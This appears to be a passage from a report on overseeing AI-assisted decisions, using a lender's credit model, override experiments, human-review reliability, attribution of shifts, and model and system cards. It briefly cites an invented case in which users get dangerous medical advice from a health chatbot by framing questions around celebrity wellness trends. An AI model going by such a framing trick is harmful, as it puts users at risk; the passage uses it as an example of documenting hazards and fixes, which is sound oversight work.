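Immigration officers who used ICE's risk tool overrode its recommendations to release someone far more often than its recommendations to detain. Again, we can't tell how many mistakes they corrected without knowing which recommendations were right.

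It also helps to record whether an override refines the model's recommendation or replaces it. For example, an underwriter might refine an approval by shortening the term of the loan, or replace a decline with an approval. If an update leads her to make more small corrections and fewer reversals, her total number of overrides may stay the same even though the model is now right more often about whether to approve the loan. A lender whose software offers only "uphold" and "overrule" would have to add a third option to see this change.

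Broader evidence gives little reason to assume that adding a reviewer improves decisions. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The meta-analysis compared working together with working separately, so it doesn't show how people adjust when one model version replaces another. If years of use have weakened the judgement of the lender's underwriter, as Srivastava and Sah suggest can happen, she would find the new model's errors harder to spot after an update, when she most needs to catch them.

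### When a reviewer may overrule

A reviewer's effect also depends on which of her judgements count. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested two rules for deciding this. It applied both rules to the same reviews, so any difference in outcome came from the reviewer's authority alone. The reviewers were AI models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, both small by current standards, so the results do not directly show how underwriters would behave.

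In the first set of 96 tasks, the reviewer saw seven possible policies and a proposal to adopt one of them. To be acceptable, a policy had to lie within a set distance of what one protected person wanted. The best policy was the acceptable one closest overall to what everyone wanted. Ali supplied three kinds of proposal for each task: the best policy, one too far from what the protected person wanted, and one that was acceptable but not the best.

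Under broad authority, the reviewer's recommendation always replaced the proposal. Under the evidence rule, it did so only if the reviewer correctly showed that the proposal broke the protective rule and that the replacement did not. Software checked both claims against the task data. A second set of 96 tasks used packages of public projects. Each package had to meet a budget limit and provide minimum coverage for a protected group before the reviewer considered its total benefit.

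| Task and reviewer | Correct proposals spoiled under broad authority | Second-best proposals changed to the best option under broad authority |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, Qwen | 85 of 96 | 2 of 96 |
| Policies, Mistral | 85 of 96 | 6 of 96 |
| Projects, Qwen | 57 of 96 | 49 of 96 |
| Projects, Mistral | 39 of 96 | 84 of 96 |

The evidence rule reduces every number in the table to zero by design, because it never lets a reviewer change a proposal that breaks no rule. The experiment measured the size of the effect. On the policy tasks, the evidence rule prevented much damage and blocked few useful corrections. On the project tasks, it also blocked most of Mistral's corrections, which were often good. Where proposals did break a rule, it had almost no downside, because the reviewers could usually supply the evidence.

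A lender could adopt a similar rule by letting the underwriter reverse a decline only if she cites a document that contradicts the summary. She could still correct a missing second income, but if the figures were accurate, she could no longer approve an applicant because of circumstances the credit policy doesn't cover, such as a new job starting next month.

Which rule works better depends on how good the proposals are, so an update to the model can change the answer. Leave aside proposals that break a rule, and let *p* be the share of the rest that are already the best option. On the project tasks with Mistral as reviewer, the evidence rule saves 40.6 percentage points on the best proposals and loses 87.5 on the others. It gives better results overall when

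40.6 × *p* > 87.5 × (1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above 68.3 percent. With Qwen as reviewer, the figure is 46.2 percent. If an update raised *p* from 60 to 75 percent, a team using Mistral would do better to switch from broad authority to the evidence rule. This assumes that the reviewer treats the new model's proposals as it treated the old one's, which an update may also change.

Ali then gave the reviewers an explicit choice to retain, replace or escalate each proposal, using 48 of the policy tasks. Neither model ever escalated. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the rule and improved none of the second-best ones. Mistral repaired 47 of the 48 violations but replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. Across the 144 reviews, Qwen's override rate was about 20 percent and Mistral's about 98 percent. These rates alone don't show that Qwen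 missed violations or that Mistral made correct proposals worse. Ali could identify both problems only because the experiment separated the three kinds of proposal.

The new options led Qwen to spoil far fewer correct proposals on the same tasks, but led Mistral to spoil more. Adding an "escalate" button to an underwriter's screen may not have the intended effect either, so the lender should check how often the underwriter uses it and on which files.

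### How good the review has to be

Approval of an AI system often rests on an assumption about human review. *READY or Not* shows how much that assumption can matter. Its test case is clinical audit. An AI agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states how confident it is. Answers below a chosen level of confidence go to a human. The expected reliability of the whole arrangement is

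*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

where *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* is the share of those that are correct, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that the human gets right. Chatrath and colleagues measured *c* and *a* for 16 AI systems. They assumed *h*, because nobody reviewed the cases.

They used 375 cases to choose a confidence level for each system and another 375 to test it. A system qualified if the lower confidence bound on *R* reached the target. The main analysis assumed that reviewers get 90 percent of cases right. For a target of 76 percent, other assumptions change how much work humans have to do:

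| Assumed success of human review | Systems that must send every case to a human | Cases reviewed, Claude Sonnet 5 | Cases reviewed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 of 16 | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 2 of 16 | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 1 of 16 | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 1 of 16 | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 0 of 16 | 25.6% | 27.2% |

A system that sends every case to a human can formally qualify, but it saves the reviewers no work. If such a system is counted as unusable, seven of the 16 systems are usable at this target when reviewers get 85 percent of cases right, but not when they get 80 percent right.

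Assuming that reviewers are more successful can also lead to a worse choice of confidence level. When Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers had an 80 percent success rate, GLM-5.2 qualified, with 37.6 percent of its cases going to review. At assumed rates of 85 percent and above, the procedure selected a looser confidence level that sent only 10.9 percent to review. The system then failed the test because too many of its own errors went through.

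In the table, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.5 and 72.8 percent. An organisation that moved from Sonnet 5 to GPT-5.4 would lose no accuracy, but under the 90 percent assumption its reviewers would have about a third more cases. Fewer cases need review with Sonnet 5 because its stated confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If the organisation hired no more reviewers, the existing ones would have less time for each case, and their success rate might fall below the assumed 90 percent.

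For each system, Chatrath and colleagues also calculated the lowest review success at which the chosen arrangement would still qualify. It is 67.7 percent for Sonnet 5, 80.5 percent for GPT-5.4 and 89.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. An organisation can check whether its reviewers meet this minimum instead of relying vaguely on "human review". It should measure their success on the cases that reach them, which are probably harder than average, and measure it again after an update, because a new version changes which cases reach them.

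The lender could calculate a similar minimum for its declined files. If the minimum is 80 percent and the senior underwriter gets 90 percent of them right, her accuracy could fall by up to 10 percentage points while she adjusts to a new model, and the lender's approval would still hold. The lender would still need to test the junior officers separately before letting them close those files.

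## Finding which part of the process changed the outcomes

In the six months after a model update, the lender's decline rate rises from 9.0 to 14.3 percent of applications. The new model could be the cause, but so could three other changes in the same months. More people with little credit history apply, the head of lending lets junior officers close half of the recommended declines, and the senior underwriters overrule the model less often. The lender needs to separate the effects of all four changes before it decides whether to go back to the old version.

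### Four factors in one rate

The lender refuses an applicant only if the model recommends a decline, or *flags* the file, and a reviewer upholds it. The decline rate is therefore the share of files that the model flags, multiplied by the share of flagged files that reviewers uphold. The first share depends on who applies as well as on the model. The second depends on who reads the file and how that person decides. In symbols,

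decline rate = [(1 − *t*) × *a* + *t* × *b*] × [(1 − *j*) × *s* + *j* × *r*]

where a "thin" file is one with little credit history, and the quantities are:

| Factor | Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case mix | *t*: share of files that are thin | 20% | 30% |
| Model recommendation | *a*: share of full files flagged | 10% | 8% |
| Model recommendation | *b*: share of thin files flagged | 50% | 45% |
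| Routing | *j*: share of flagged files that go to junior officers | 0% | 50% |
| Reviewer decision | *s*: share of flags that seniors uphold | 50% | 60% |
| Reviewer decision | *r*: share of flags that juniors uphold | 90% | 90% |

Before the change, the model flagged 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 18 percent of files and the seniors upheld half of those flags, so 9.0 percent of all files had an upheld flag. After the change, the model flagged 0.7 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 19.1 percent of files and reviewers upheld 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 75 percent of those flags, so the share of files with an upheld flag rose to 14.3 percent.

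The junior officers closed no loan files before the change, so their earlier rate of 90 percent comes from the small-overdraft queue, where they already made the decisions. The formula also assumes that reviewers uphold flags on thin and full files equally often. A lender with enough files should use a separate rate for each.

### Changing one factor at a time

The lender can start from the old figures and replace them with the new ones one factor at a time, leaving each change in place:

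| Step | Decline rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Old process | 9.00% | |
| New model | 7.70% | −1.30 |
| New case mix | 9.55% | +1.85 |
| Half of flagged files go to junior officers | 13.37% | +3.82 |
| Seniors uphold 60 percent | 14.33% | +0.96 |

On these figures, the update lowered declines, but the total rose because the other three factors outweighed it. With today's applicants and reviewers, going back to the old model's flag rates would raise the decline rate further, to 0.22 × 0.75 = 16.5 percent.

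The effect of each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. Sending half of the flagged files to junior officers raises the uphold rate by 20 percentage points if the seniors uphold 50 percent, but by only 15 if they uphold 60 percent. Each extra point in the uphold rate also affects more applicants when the model flags more files. Reversing the order of the four changes makes case mix the largest factor instead of the reassignment.

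Four factors can go in 24 different orders. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it, averages each factor's contribution over all of them:

| Factor | First order | Reverse order | Shapley average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | −1.30 | −2.18 | −1.75 |
| Case mix | +1.85 | +3.00 | +2.43 |
| Decision authority | +3.82 | +2.70 | +3.25 |
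| Senior reviewers' behaviour | +0.96 | +1.80 | +1.39 |

Apart from rounding, the averages add up to the total rise of 5.3 points. They are a reasonable way to report each factor's contribution because they don't depend on which factor the analyst changed first. They are less useful for choosing a remedy. To see what a rollback would do, the credit committee would compare 14.3 percent with 16.5 percent directly.

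### How many cases took a different path

The lender can also measure how far the decision paths shifted, whatever the outcomes were:

| Path | Before | After | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved without review | 82.0% | 80.9% | −1.10 |
| Reviewed by a senior underwriter | 18.0% | 9.55% | −8.45 |
| Reviewed by a junior officer | 0% | 9.55% | +9.55 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of these differences, ignoring their signs. Here it is (1.10 + 8.45 + 9.55) / 2 = 9.55 percent. This is the smallest share of cases that would have to switch paths to turn the old pattern into the new one.

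If only the model had changed, the distance would have been 2.6 percent. With both the new model and the new case mix, it was 1.1 percent, because the model flags fewer files of each kind but more of the files are thin. Someone tracking only the number of files that reach a reviewer would therefore have seen almost no change, although both factors changed who got a loan.

The result depends on how finely the lender divides the paths. If it counts thin and full files separately, the distance rises to 16.05 percent, because the measure then also includes the change in applicants. The lender should fix the list of paths in advance so that figures from different quarters are comparable. The distance would be zero if the only change were that seniors upheld more flags, so the lender has to read it alongside the decline rate.

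### Attribution methods and what they assume

Statisticians have developed the same idea for systems with many more variables. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) breaks a system into causal mechanisms, each describing how one variable depends on its direct causes. It replaces old mechanisms with new ones and uses Shapley values to divide the resulting change among the mechanisms. The method suits questions about what changed the decline rate.

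The lender may care more about how often the model is wrong. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) applies Shapley values to changes in a model's performance. The method reweights existing cases to estimate how the model would have performed if only some of the mechanisms had changed. To imitate the lender's new case mix with last year's files, an analyst would count each thin file 1.5 times (30/20) and each full file 0.875 times (70/80).

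The researchers tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The model was trained on data from four hospitals in the Midwest of the United States and applied to four in the South. Before the test, the researchers removed some of the older patients from the Midwestern data. The model's error, measured by the Brier score, was 0.0366 higher in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of that, or 29.5 percent, to differences in patients' ages. After the researchers added older patients to the training data, performance in the South improved by 10.8 percent and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6 percent. This shows that the method can find a cause the researchers introduced themselves, but it is harder to verify that it has found an unknown one.

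The method requires a correct causal diagram in which every variable is observed. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two different changes cause the same loss of performance, so no one can tell from the loss alone which change happened. The lender could face this problem with its thin files. Their share may have risen from 20 to 30 percent because more young people applied, which is a change in case mix, or because a faulty connection to the credit bureau left reports incomplete, which is a change in case evidence.

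*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) describes a useful clue, a variable that changes even though its direct causes have not. If applicants' ages and borrowing frequency are the same as before but more of their credit files are thin, the lender should check the connection.

Reweighting also works only for situations that occurred before the change. No junior officer had closed a loan file by then, so the lender had no such files to reweight and used the 90 percent figure from the overdraft queue instead. The largest factor in the breakdown depends on that figure. If junior officers would have upheld only 80 percent of the old model's flags on loan files, part of what the table assigns to decision authority is their response to the new model.

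Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with unfamiliar cases by setting them apart. Their example is a model that predicts whether people have jobs. Its accuracy was 70 percent in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61 percent in Maryland. They compare the two states only on the kinds of people common in both, which divides the loss into three parts:

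- Maryland has more of the familiar people whom the model already found difficult.
- Similar people are more or less likely to have a job in Maryland than in West Virginia.
- Maryland has people of kinds that were rare or absent in West Virginia.

Reweighting the old data may fix the first problem, while the other two usually require new data. Cai and colleagues concede that the line between the two parts that concern case mix can be somewhat arbitrary. Any delivery-app workers missing from the lender's old files would belong in the last part.

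*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) lets the mechanisms change but assumes the causal diagram stays the same. An update that gives the model access to a payroll database breaks this assumption, because it adds a cause the old process didn't have.

### Why the breakdown is not yet a causal explanation

The lender's table shows how the decline rate would change if only one figure changed at a time, but a change in one figure may have caused changes in others.

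The most likely link is between the new model and the senior underwriters, who may uphold more of its flags because it is right more often or because they check less. In either case, the update caused the share of flags upheld to rise from 50 to 60 percent, so a fair estimate of the update's effect has to include that rise. With the old applicants and no junior officers, the new model and the seniors' response to it would together have raised the decline rate slightly, from 9.00 percent to 9.24 percent (0.154 × 0.60).

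With the new applicants and junior officers already in place, the same update and senior response lower the decline rate from 15.4 to 14.3 percent. The seniors now review only half of the flagged files, so their response matters less. Whether the update raised or lowered declines therefore depends on why the seniors changed their behaviour and on what else the lender had already changed.

The model can also change the case mix. If brokers notice that the lender now accepts more applicants with little credit history, they will send it more of them.

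The seniors' uphold rate could also have changed even if they judge files the same way as before. The formula is valid only if the junior officers receive a representative half of the flagged files. If the head of lending gives the juniors the doubtful files because those take longest, the seniors are left with clearer cases and will uphold a larger share of them.

### Designs that separate the causes

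To settle such questions, the lender has to arrange the work so that some factors stay the same while others change. Five designs are realistic for a lender:

| Design | What the lender does | What it identifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs stored files through both versions | The model's effect on recommendations for past applicants | How reviewers respond |
| Shadow run | Runs the unused version on live files in the background | The model's effect on recommendations for current applicants | How reviewers respond |
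| Staggered rollout | Moves underwriters to the new version on different, randomly chosen dates | The update's effect on decisions, including how underwriters adapt | Which feature of the new output caused it |
| Random assignment of files | Draws lots to decide whether a junior or a senior reviews each flagged file | The effect of who has authority | Whether the effect would be the same with another model |
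| Overlapping reviewers | Has two people judge some of the same files independently | Differences in strictness between them | Which of them is right |

Replaying last year's files through the new model would show that it flags 15.4 percent of them, compared with 18 percent for the old model. The replay needs the evidence as it stood at the time, since a credit report fetched today may include debts the applicant didn't have then. A shadow run, in which both models process this year's applications, would show the old model flagging 22 percent and the new one 19.1 percent. The lender has to do the shadow run before the provider retires the old model.

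Assigning files at random gives junior and senior reviewers the same mix, including doubtful files. Suppose juniors uphold 90 percent of 200 randomly assigned files and seniors uphold 60 percent of another 200. The difference of 30 points has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is clearly not due to chance. The head of lending can use these rates to estimate the effect of returning every flagged file to the seniors. If they still upheld 60 percent despite twice the workload, the decline rate would fall from 14.3 to about 11.5 percent.

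Measuring how reviewers adapt is harder. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with the way behaviour changes with repeated use. They define four effects. Their definitions compare people who have an algorithm's help with people who don't, but the lender could compare the new version with the old one. With invented uphold rates for the same month, the effects might look like this:

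| Underwriters | Uphold rate |
|---|---|
| Still on the old version | 50% |
| Using the new version for the first time | 53% |
| On the new version for three months | 60% |
| Back on the old version after three months on the new one | 56% |

The *immediate effect* is 53 − 50 = 3 points, and the *habituation effect*, which comes from getting used to the new version, is 60 − 53 = 7 points. They add up to the *global effect* of 10 points. A short pilot in which every underwriter was new to the version would have found the 3 points but missed the other 7. The *skilling effect*, which remains after someone loses access to the new version, is 56 − 50 = 6 points, so the lender would not immediately return to its earlier behaviour if it rolled back.

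To measure all four, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning reviewers to groups. One group has the algorithm throughout, another never has it, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. Comparing groups in the same month removes the effect of anything that influences every group, such as a new mix of applicants, as long as each group receives comparable files.

A simpler design would assign each reviewer permanently to one version. The lender could then estimate the global effect, sometimes with fewer people, but not how much of it came from habituation. Another simpler design would randomise by file, so the same underwriter would see new summaries on some files and old ones on others, and what she learned from one kind would affect how she treated the other. Wang and Baiocchi show that this biases the estimate when people come to rely too much on the algorithm, grow tired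 of its alerts or gradually learn when to trust it. However, their own design gives less precise estimates.

A small lender may not be able to use this design. With only four underwriters, differences between them could easily hide a ten-point effect. The design also assumes that reviewers don't influence one another, which is doubtful if they discuss the new summaries. The algorithm has to stay fixed throughout, so an unannounced update halfway through would spoil the comparison.

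### An interviewing agent and its reviewers

A study of a deployed AI agent shows the importance of overlapping reviewers. In the working paper *Reliability of AI Agents* (October 2026), Zhang and Esposito followed Zara, an agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruitment company micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers watched recordings of 2,611 interviews in 14 batches. They scored each interview on nine groups of items, such as delays, interruptions and frozen video. The study's reliability index is the average of the nine scores.

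Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each later batch, while a third reviewer scored part of one. On the same batches, B's index scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. The batch a recording came from explained 1.4 percent of the variation in scores. Batch and reviewer together explained 16.2 percent.

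The study treats each score as a sum,

score = reliability in that batch + reviewer's severity + noise

so the average of a batch falls when a stricter reviewer scores more of it, even if the agent is just as good. B scored 112 of the 260 recordings in the batch of 10 August, or 43 percent, and none in the batch of 9 May. The new reviewer alone therefore pulled the average down by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations. The agent's adjusted score rose by 0.48 over the same period, but the raw average rose by only 0.13.

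Over the whole period, the raw trend was almost flat, at 0.002 standard deviations a month. After adjustment for reviewers, it was 0.102 a month. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, give a trend of 0.124 a month, which is good evidence that the improvement doesn't come from the statistical method.

B was stricter than A on only some items. The two reviewers agreed on whether the video had frozen and disagreed most on how long a delay was too long. Within the same batches, B's rate of flagging critical failures was 2.2 percentage points lower than A's. Adjusting all of B's scores by the same amount for strictness would therefore have corrected some items and distorted others. Zhang and Esposito advise having two reviewers score the same part of every batch and estimating their differences item by item. They would treat a new version of an AI judge as a new reviewer.

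### Launch dates as a check, and how long a result lasts

The company changed the agent's software three times in this period. For each change, Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches before it with the two after. They also used a placebo date, when the model's vendor launched a new version that the company didn't use. The agent ran on fixed model versions, so its scores should not have moved then.

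| Event | Change in index, standard deviations | Change in critical failures, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Company's release, 12 April | +0.20 | +4.7 |
| Vendor launch (placebo), 23 April | +0.02 | +4.0 |
| Company's release, 16 July | 0.00 | −0.8 |
| Company's release, 29 July | +0.12 | −0.7 |

As expected, the index rose clearly in early April and barely at the vendor's launch. The placebo is less helpful for critical failures, because the two April comparisons share some batches. The vendor also launched models on 7 and 9 July, but those dates were too close to the company's own release to serve as placebos. Each comparison uses only four batches, and the p-value for the April rise is 0.008 if recordings in a batch are treated as independent and 0.29 if they are not. The table shows which changes coincided with the releases, but it can't establish what the releases caused.

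The largest jump, 0.34 standard deviations, came between 21 May and 1 June, when the company logged no releases. Zhang and Esposito can't tell whether someone changed a setting without logging it, the vendor changed the model without renaming it, or the applicant pool changed.

From movements of this kind, the study estimates how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. If *P* is the uncertainty (as a variance) just after an evaluation and *q* is the variance that unlogged changes add each week, the uncertainty after *h* weeks is

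*P* + *q* × *h*

The square root of *q* is about 0.086 standard deviations. Without a new evaluation, the uncertainty in the company's estimate of the agent's reliability would be 0.18 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.25 after eight. The uncertainty would reach 0.20, the size of the April change, after about five weeks. From then on, the company could no longer tell whether a change that large had happened.

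Five weeks is a very rough estimate. The 95 percent interval for the weekly movement gives a range of 1 to 21 weeks, and the formula assumes steady drift, whereas the index moved in a few jumps. If the calculation excludes the late May jump as well as the three releases, the study could not detect any remaining drift. A lender should use the method to estimate its own figure. The same evaluation may stay valid much longer if the lender logs every setting and its applicants hardly change.

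### Limits of the interview study

Candidates' complaints are consistent with the adjusted scores. From May to September, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10 percent a month relative to tickets about technical problems. The number of interview tickets stayed roughly flat while the number of interviews grew. However, complaints depend on who complains as well as on what goes wrong.

The candidates changed. Software jobs rose from 17 to 27 percent of interviews between March and May, and referrals fell from 79 percent of applicants for jobs posted in April to 44 percent for those posted in August. The recordings contain nothing about the candidate or the job, so the study can't adjust for these changes. It also can't detect a shift in standards that both reviewers shared. For an unknown part of the period, a software fault overwrote some recordings, which may have made the agent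 look worse than it was.

The detailed questions on the scoring form also missed something that affected reviewers' overall impression. In a version still under development, that impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the nine detailed scores hardly changed. A lender that checks summaries against a list should therefore keep one question about the summary as a whole.

Zhang and Esposito don't claim that the evaluations improved the agent, because the company evaluated all of the agent and left nothing to compare it with. The reviewers' pay totalled $7,806 a month, and Zhang and Esposito can only calculate how much of the fall in complaints the evaluation programme would need to have caused to justify that cost.

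Both authors have ties to the company. Esposito is micro1's chief economist. Zhang, whom the company's website lists under Harvard University, had already written *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) with him and micro1's chief executive. *No Last Mile* argues that demand for human evaluation of AI will last even as models improve. Micro1 recruits people for AI-training work, so it stands to gain if other companies accept that view. The finding about reviewers doesn't depend on that view, since anyone with the scores could check the difference between A and B. But the study covers one agent at one company, and its data come from that company.

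The reviewers in this study also had no influence on what happened to candidates. They scored recordings after the interviews, so B's strictness was a measurement error that the study was right to remove. At the lender, a strict underwriter refuses real applicants. If she scores old summaries as a test, the lender should adjust for her strictness. But when the lender explains the rise in its decline rate, it has to include her strictness as one of the causes.

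## What model cards leave out and which records can coordinate a change

To separate the causes of its rising decline rate, the lender needed a record of when the model, the reviewers and the rules on who may close a file had each changed. A model usually comes with a document called a model card.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document to accompany a trained model and show prospective users what it was for and how well it worked for different people. Its sections cover the model's details, its intended use, the factors that may affect its results (such as the group a person belongs to), the metrics, the evaluation and training data, the results for each group, ethical considerations, and caveats. The proposed readers ranged from developers to policymakers and people affected by a model. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway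 Architecture* (Huijts and Suilen, 2025) describes how Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, made cards a standard format aimed at people who build with models, while commercial providers turned them into compliance documents. Huijts and Suilen consider these documents better at protecting the provider than at helping an institution decide.

Suppose the lender is about to move from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6 Luna and has a complete and accurate card for the new model. Its staff will have questions like these:

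| Team | Question | Can the card answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriting | What does the new model tend to get wrong? | Partly, but not on this lender's files or compared with the old model |
| Underwriting | May junior officers still close declined files? | No |
| Compliance | Did the developer intend the model for credit decisions? | Yes |
| Compliance | Which of our approvals have lapsed? | No |
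| Operations | How many more files will reach a reviewer? | No |
| Operations | Which prompt, threshold and guidance notes are in use? | No |
| Audit | How did the developer test the model? | Yes |
| Audit | Who approved the switch here, and on what evidence? | No |

Most of the missing answers concern the lender. No developer could supply them, so better-kept model cards would not solve this problem.

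### Cards that are missing, thin or out of date

Many models have no card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found a card for 67 percent of them. The median card had about 238 words. When developers adapted an existing model, the new model's card tended to be shorter and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. A lender that picks an adapted version of a well-known model may therefore get less documentation than the original had.

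Popular models are better documented. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75 percent had fields about safety. Among these 500, the number of downloads was almost unrelated to how thorough the card was. The developer's identity mattered more. The paper measured thoroughness by counting safety-related keywords, which is crude because a card can mention bias without reporting any test for it. It found many warnings of this sort, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", with no description of when it does so.

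Cards are also hard to compare. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section names in 100 cards, and usage information appeared under 97 different headings. More than 90 percent of the cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 60 percent covered unsuitable uses. To have software list the differences between the old model's card and the new one's, the lender would first have to work out which sections corresponded.

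Mamirov and colleagues also observe that developers seldom revise the documentation after a major update or a new safety measure, but their percentages measure what the cards contain, not how out of date the cards are. Even a recent document may not identify the exact snapshot tested, as with OpenAI's report on GPT-5.

Developers could fix all of this with common headings, dates and exact version names. That would help the lender's compliance and audit teams, but its operations team would still not know which threshold was in use.

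### A good card for the wrong object

Chae and colleagues argue that a model card can pass on information but cannot set rules or divide responsibility between a developer and the companies that build on its model. They want to do both through an acceptable use policy, which would state what users may and may not do with the model, and a licence, which would make the policy legally binding.

At present these documents often aren't linked. Chae and colleagues could find an acceptable use policy through the card or licence for only 21 percent of the 500 models. Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19 percent of the sample, have a usage policy, but neither their cards nor their licences refer to it. Most are released under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that grants broad rights without restricting the purpose of use. A lender could read a Qwen model's card and licence carefully without learning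 that the policy exists.

The cards also rarely disclose whether a model was trained on another model's output. If a lender replaces a model to get rid of a known bias, and the new model was trained on the old one's output, the new model may have the same bias. The lender would not know to look for it.

Better policies and licences would settle more of what the developer expects of the lender, but not what the head of lending may delegate to junior officers. The lender needs its own rule for that delegation, a named person who can change the rule, and software that enforces it.

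Hatherley's doubt about general notices also applies to model cards. Even if the developer rewrote the card after every update, an underwriter would not learn from it why two similar applicants got different recommendations.

### What cards can do when an organisation builds on them

Model cards help people choose a model, and the lender needs that help when it compares GPT-6 Luna with the alternatives. They were not designed for running a lending department, so it would be unfair to count the missing staffing rules as a defect.

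A stronger defence of model cards is that they can be expanded into system cards, which also describe the software around the model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their main models, and Meta has published 22 for systems such as those that rank posts on Facebook and Instagram. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), most system cards still focus on the model and say little about document stores, access controls or logging. Most are also web pages or PDFs that software can't easily check.

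Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose generating the card automatically each time the developer builds and installs the system. The software would collect the model version, filter settings, test results and known hazards from the places where engineers already keep them, sign the card and store it with the release. Anyone could compare two versions line by line, and the software could block a release if, for example, a known hazard had no fix or the filter had gone back to an older version.

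In the paper's invented example, users of a health chatbot discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer gives the problem an identifier, makes a safety filter more sensitive, and adds a line to the chatbot's prompt. Version 1.3 of the chatbot's card then lists the hazard, both fixes and the date. The underlying model has not changed, so a model card might have stayed the same.

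A generated card could cover several rows of the table for the lender, because its software already holds the prompt, the threshold and the document collection. The card could also include who may close a declined file, if the lender enforced that rule through user permissions and not just by an email from the head of lending. It would omit the underwriter's habits, because no settings file contains them.

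Model cards have also been used to control access. Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university of applied sciences, ran a six-month pilot with 300 users on a system that Huijts and Suilen built and describe. Students and staff reached several companies' models through one gateway. The university wrote its own card for each model, with twelve sections that included where the data went, what the model cost, alternatives to it and who could use it. When someone chose a model that needed consent, a window blocked access until they ticked a separate box for each main risk. For one Claude model, these risks were processing in the United States, undisclosed training data, invented answers and cost. Users could withdraw consent later, which blocked the model again.

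After an update, the lender could likewise require each underwriter to acknowledge the new model's known faults before opening a file. It would first have to clear the earlier acknowledgements, because Fontys users normally consented to each model only once. The acknowledgement would show that an underwriter had seen the warning, but not whether she acted on it. Huijts and Suilen have not yet tested whether the information leads users to make better choices.

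In the pilot, the cards helped control who used a model, but the university did not yet use them to approve models. The technical team decided which models to offer much less formally, without written criteria or an approval chain, and added Claude Sonnet 4.5 a day after its release. Huijts and Suilen recommend that in future an authorised body approve each model on the basis of its card.

### Records of tests and decisions

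Other proposals start from what the organisation does with a model. *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) proposes that the team deploying a system complete a card after every round of testing, even if it decides not to release anything. The card includes the prompt, the documents supplied, the models considered, the marking rules, the scores, the accountable contact and the release decision, and the team must give its reasons for each choice. If someone suggests a prompt that failed a year ago, a colleague can look up what went wrong.

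They tried the cards at Redo.io, a legal nonprofit that Komarla founded. Its system drafts reports on racial disparities in sentencing, which attorneys review before filing. In the second round, the team compared 11 model configurations, chose one of the Claude Opus configurations and tested it on 30 reports. An AI judge gave the reports an average score of 0.92 out of 1, and three experts gave them 0.88.

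The card shows why the team still didn't release that version. Agreement between the experts' scores was only 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so the team did not treat their average as reliable. The judge gave the model 0.74 for comparing statistical methods and 0.75 for stating the limits of the data. The team had given comparing methods five times the usual weight when choosing a model, because it had been the weakest point in the previous round, but the judge's score for it rose by only 0.05. The card also records that the team had set no minimum scores in advance.

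This is more useful to a lender than a high average on a model card. But the new prompt, the added documents and the choice of model came in the same round, so nobody can tell from the card which improved the scores. Komarla and Szymanski acknowledge this, and add that attorneys without technical training would need a plainer summary. The transition report that Ciaperoni and colleagues propose addresses cause, but only for changes in the model.

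A record for each decision goes into finer detail. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, proposes a protocol with four kinds of record, which together follow one decision to its result. If the lender's system refused a loan, they might look like this:

- A *decision* record contains the order to refuse and the policy behind it.
- A *control* record reports that one program sent the order or that another received it.
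- An *execution* record reports that the mail system sent the letter, failed to send it or held it back.
- An *effect* record reports what someone or something then observed, such as the letter in the applicant's online account.

Keeping these apart prevents the lender from treating an order as proof that it was carried out. Software can also compare the authorised action with the one the system carried out. The two would not match if, for example, the applicant received a different letter from the one the underwriter approved. A missing record is not counted as a success.

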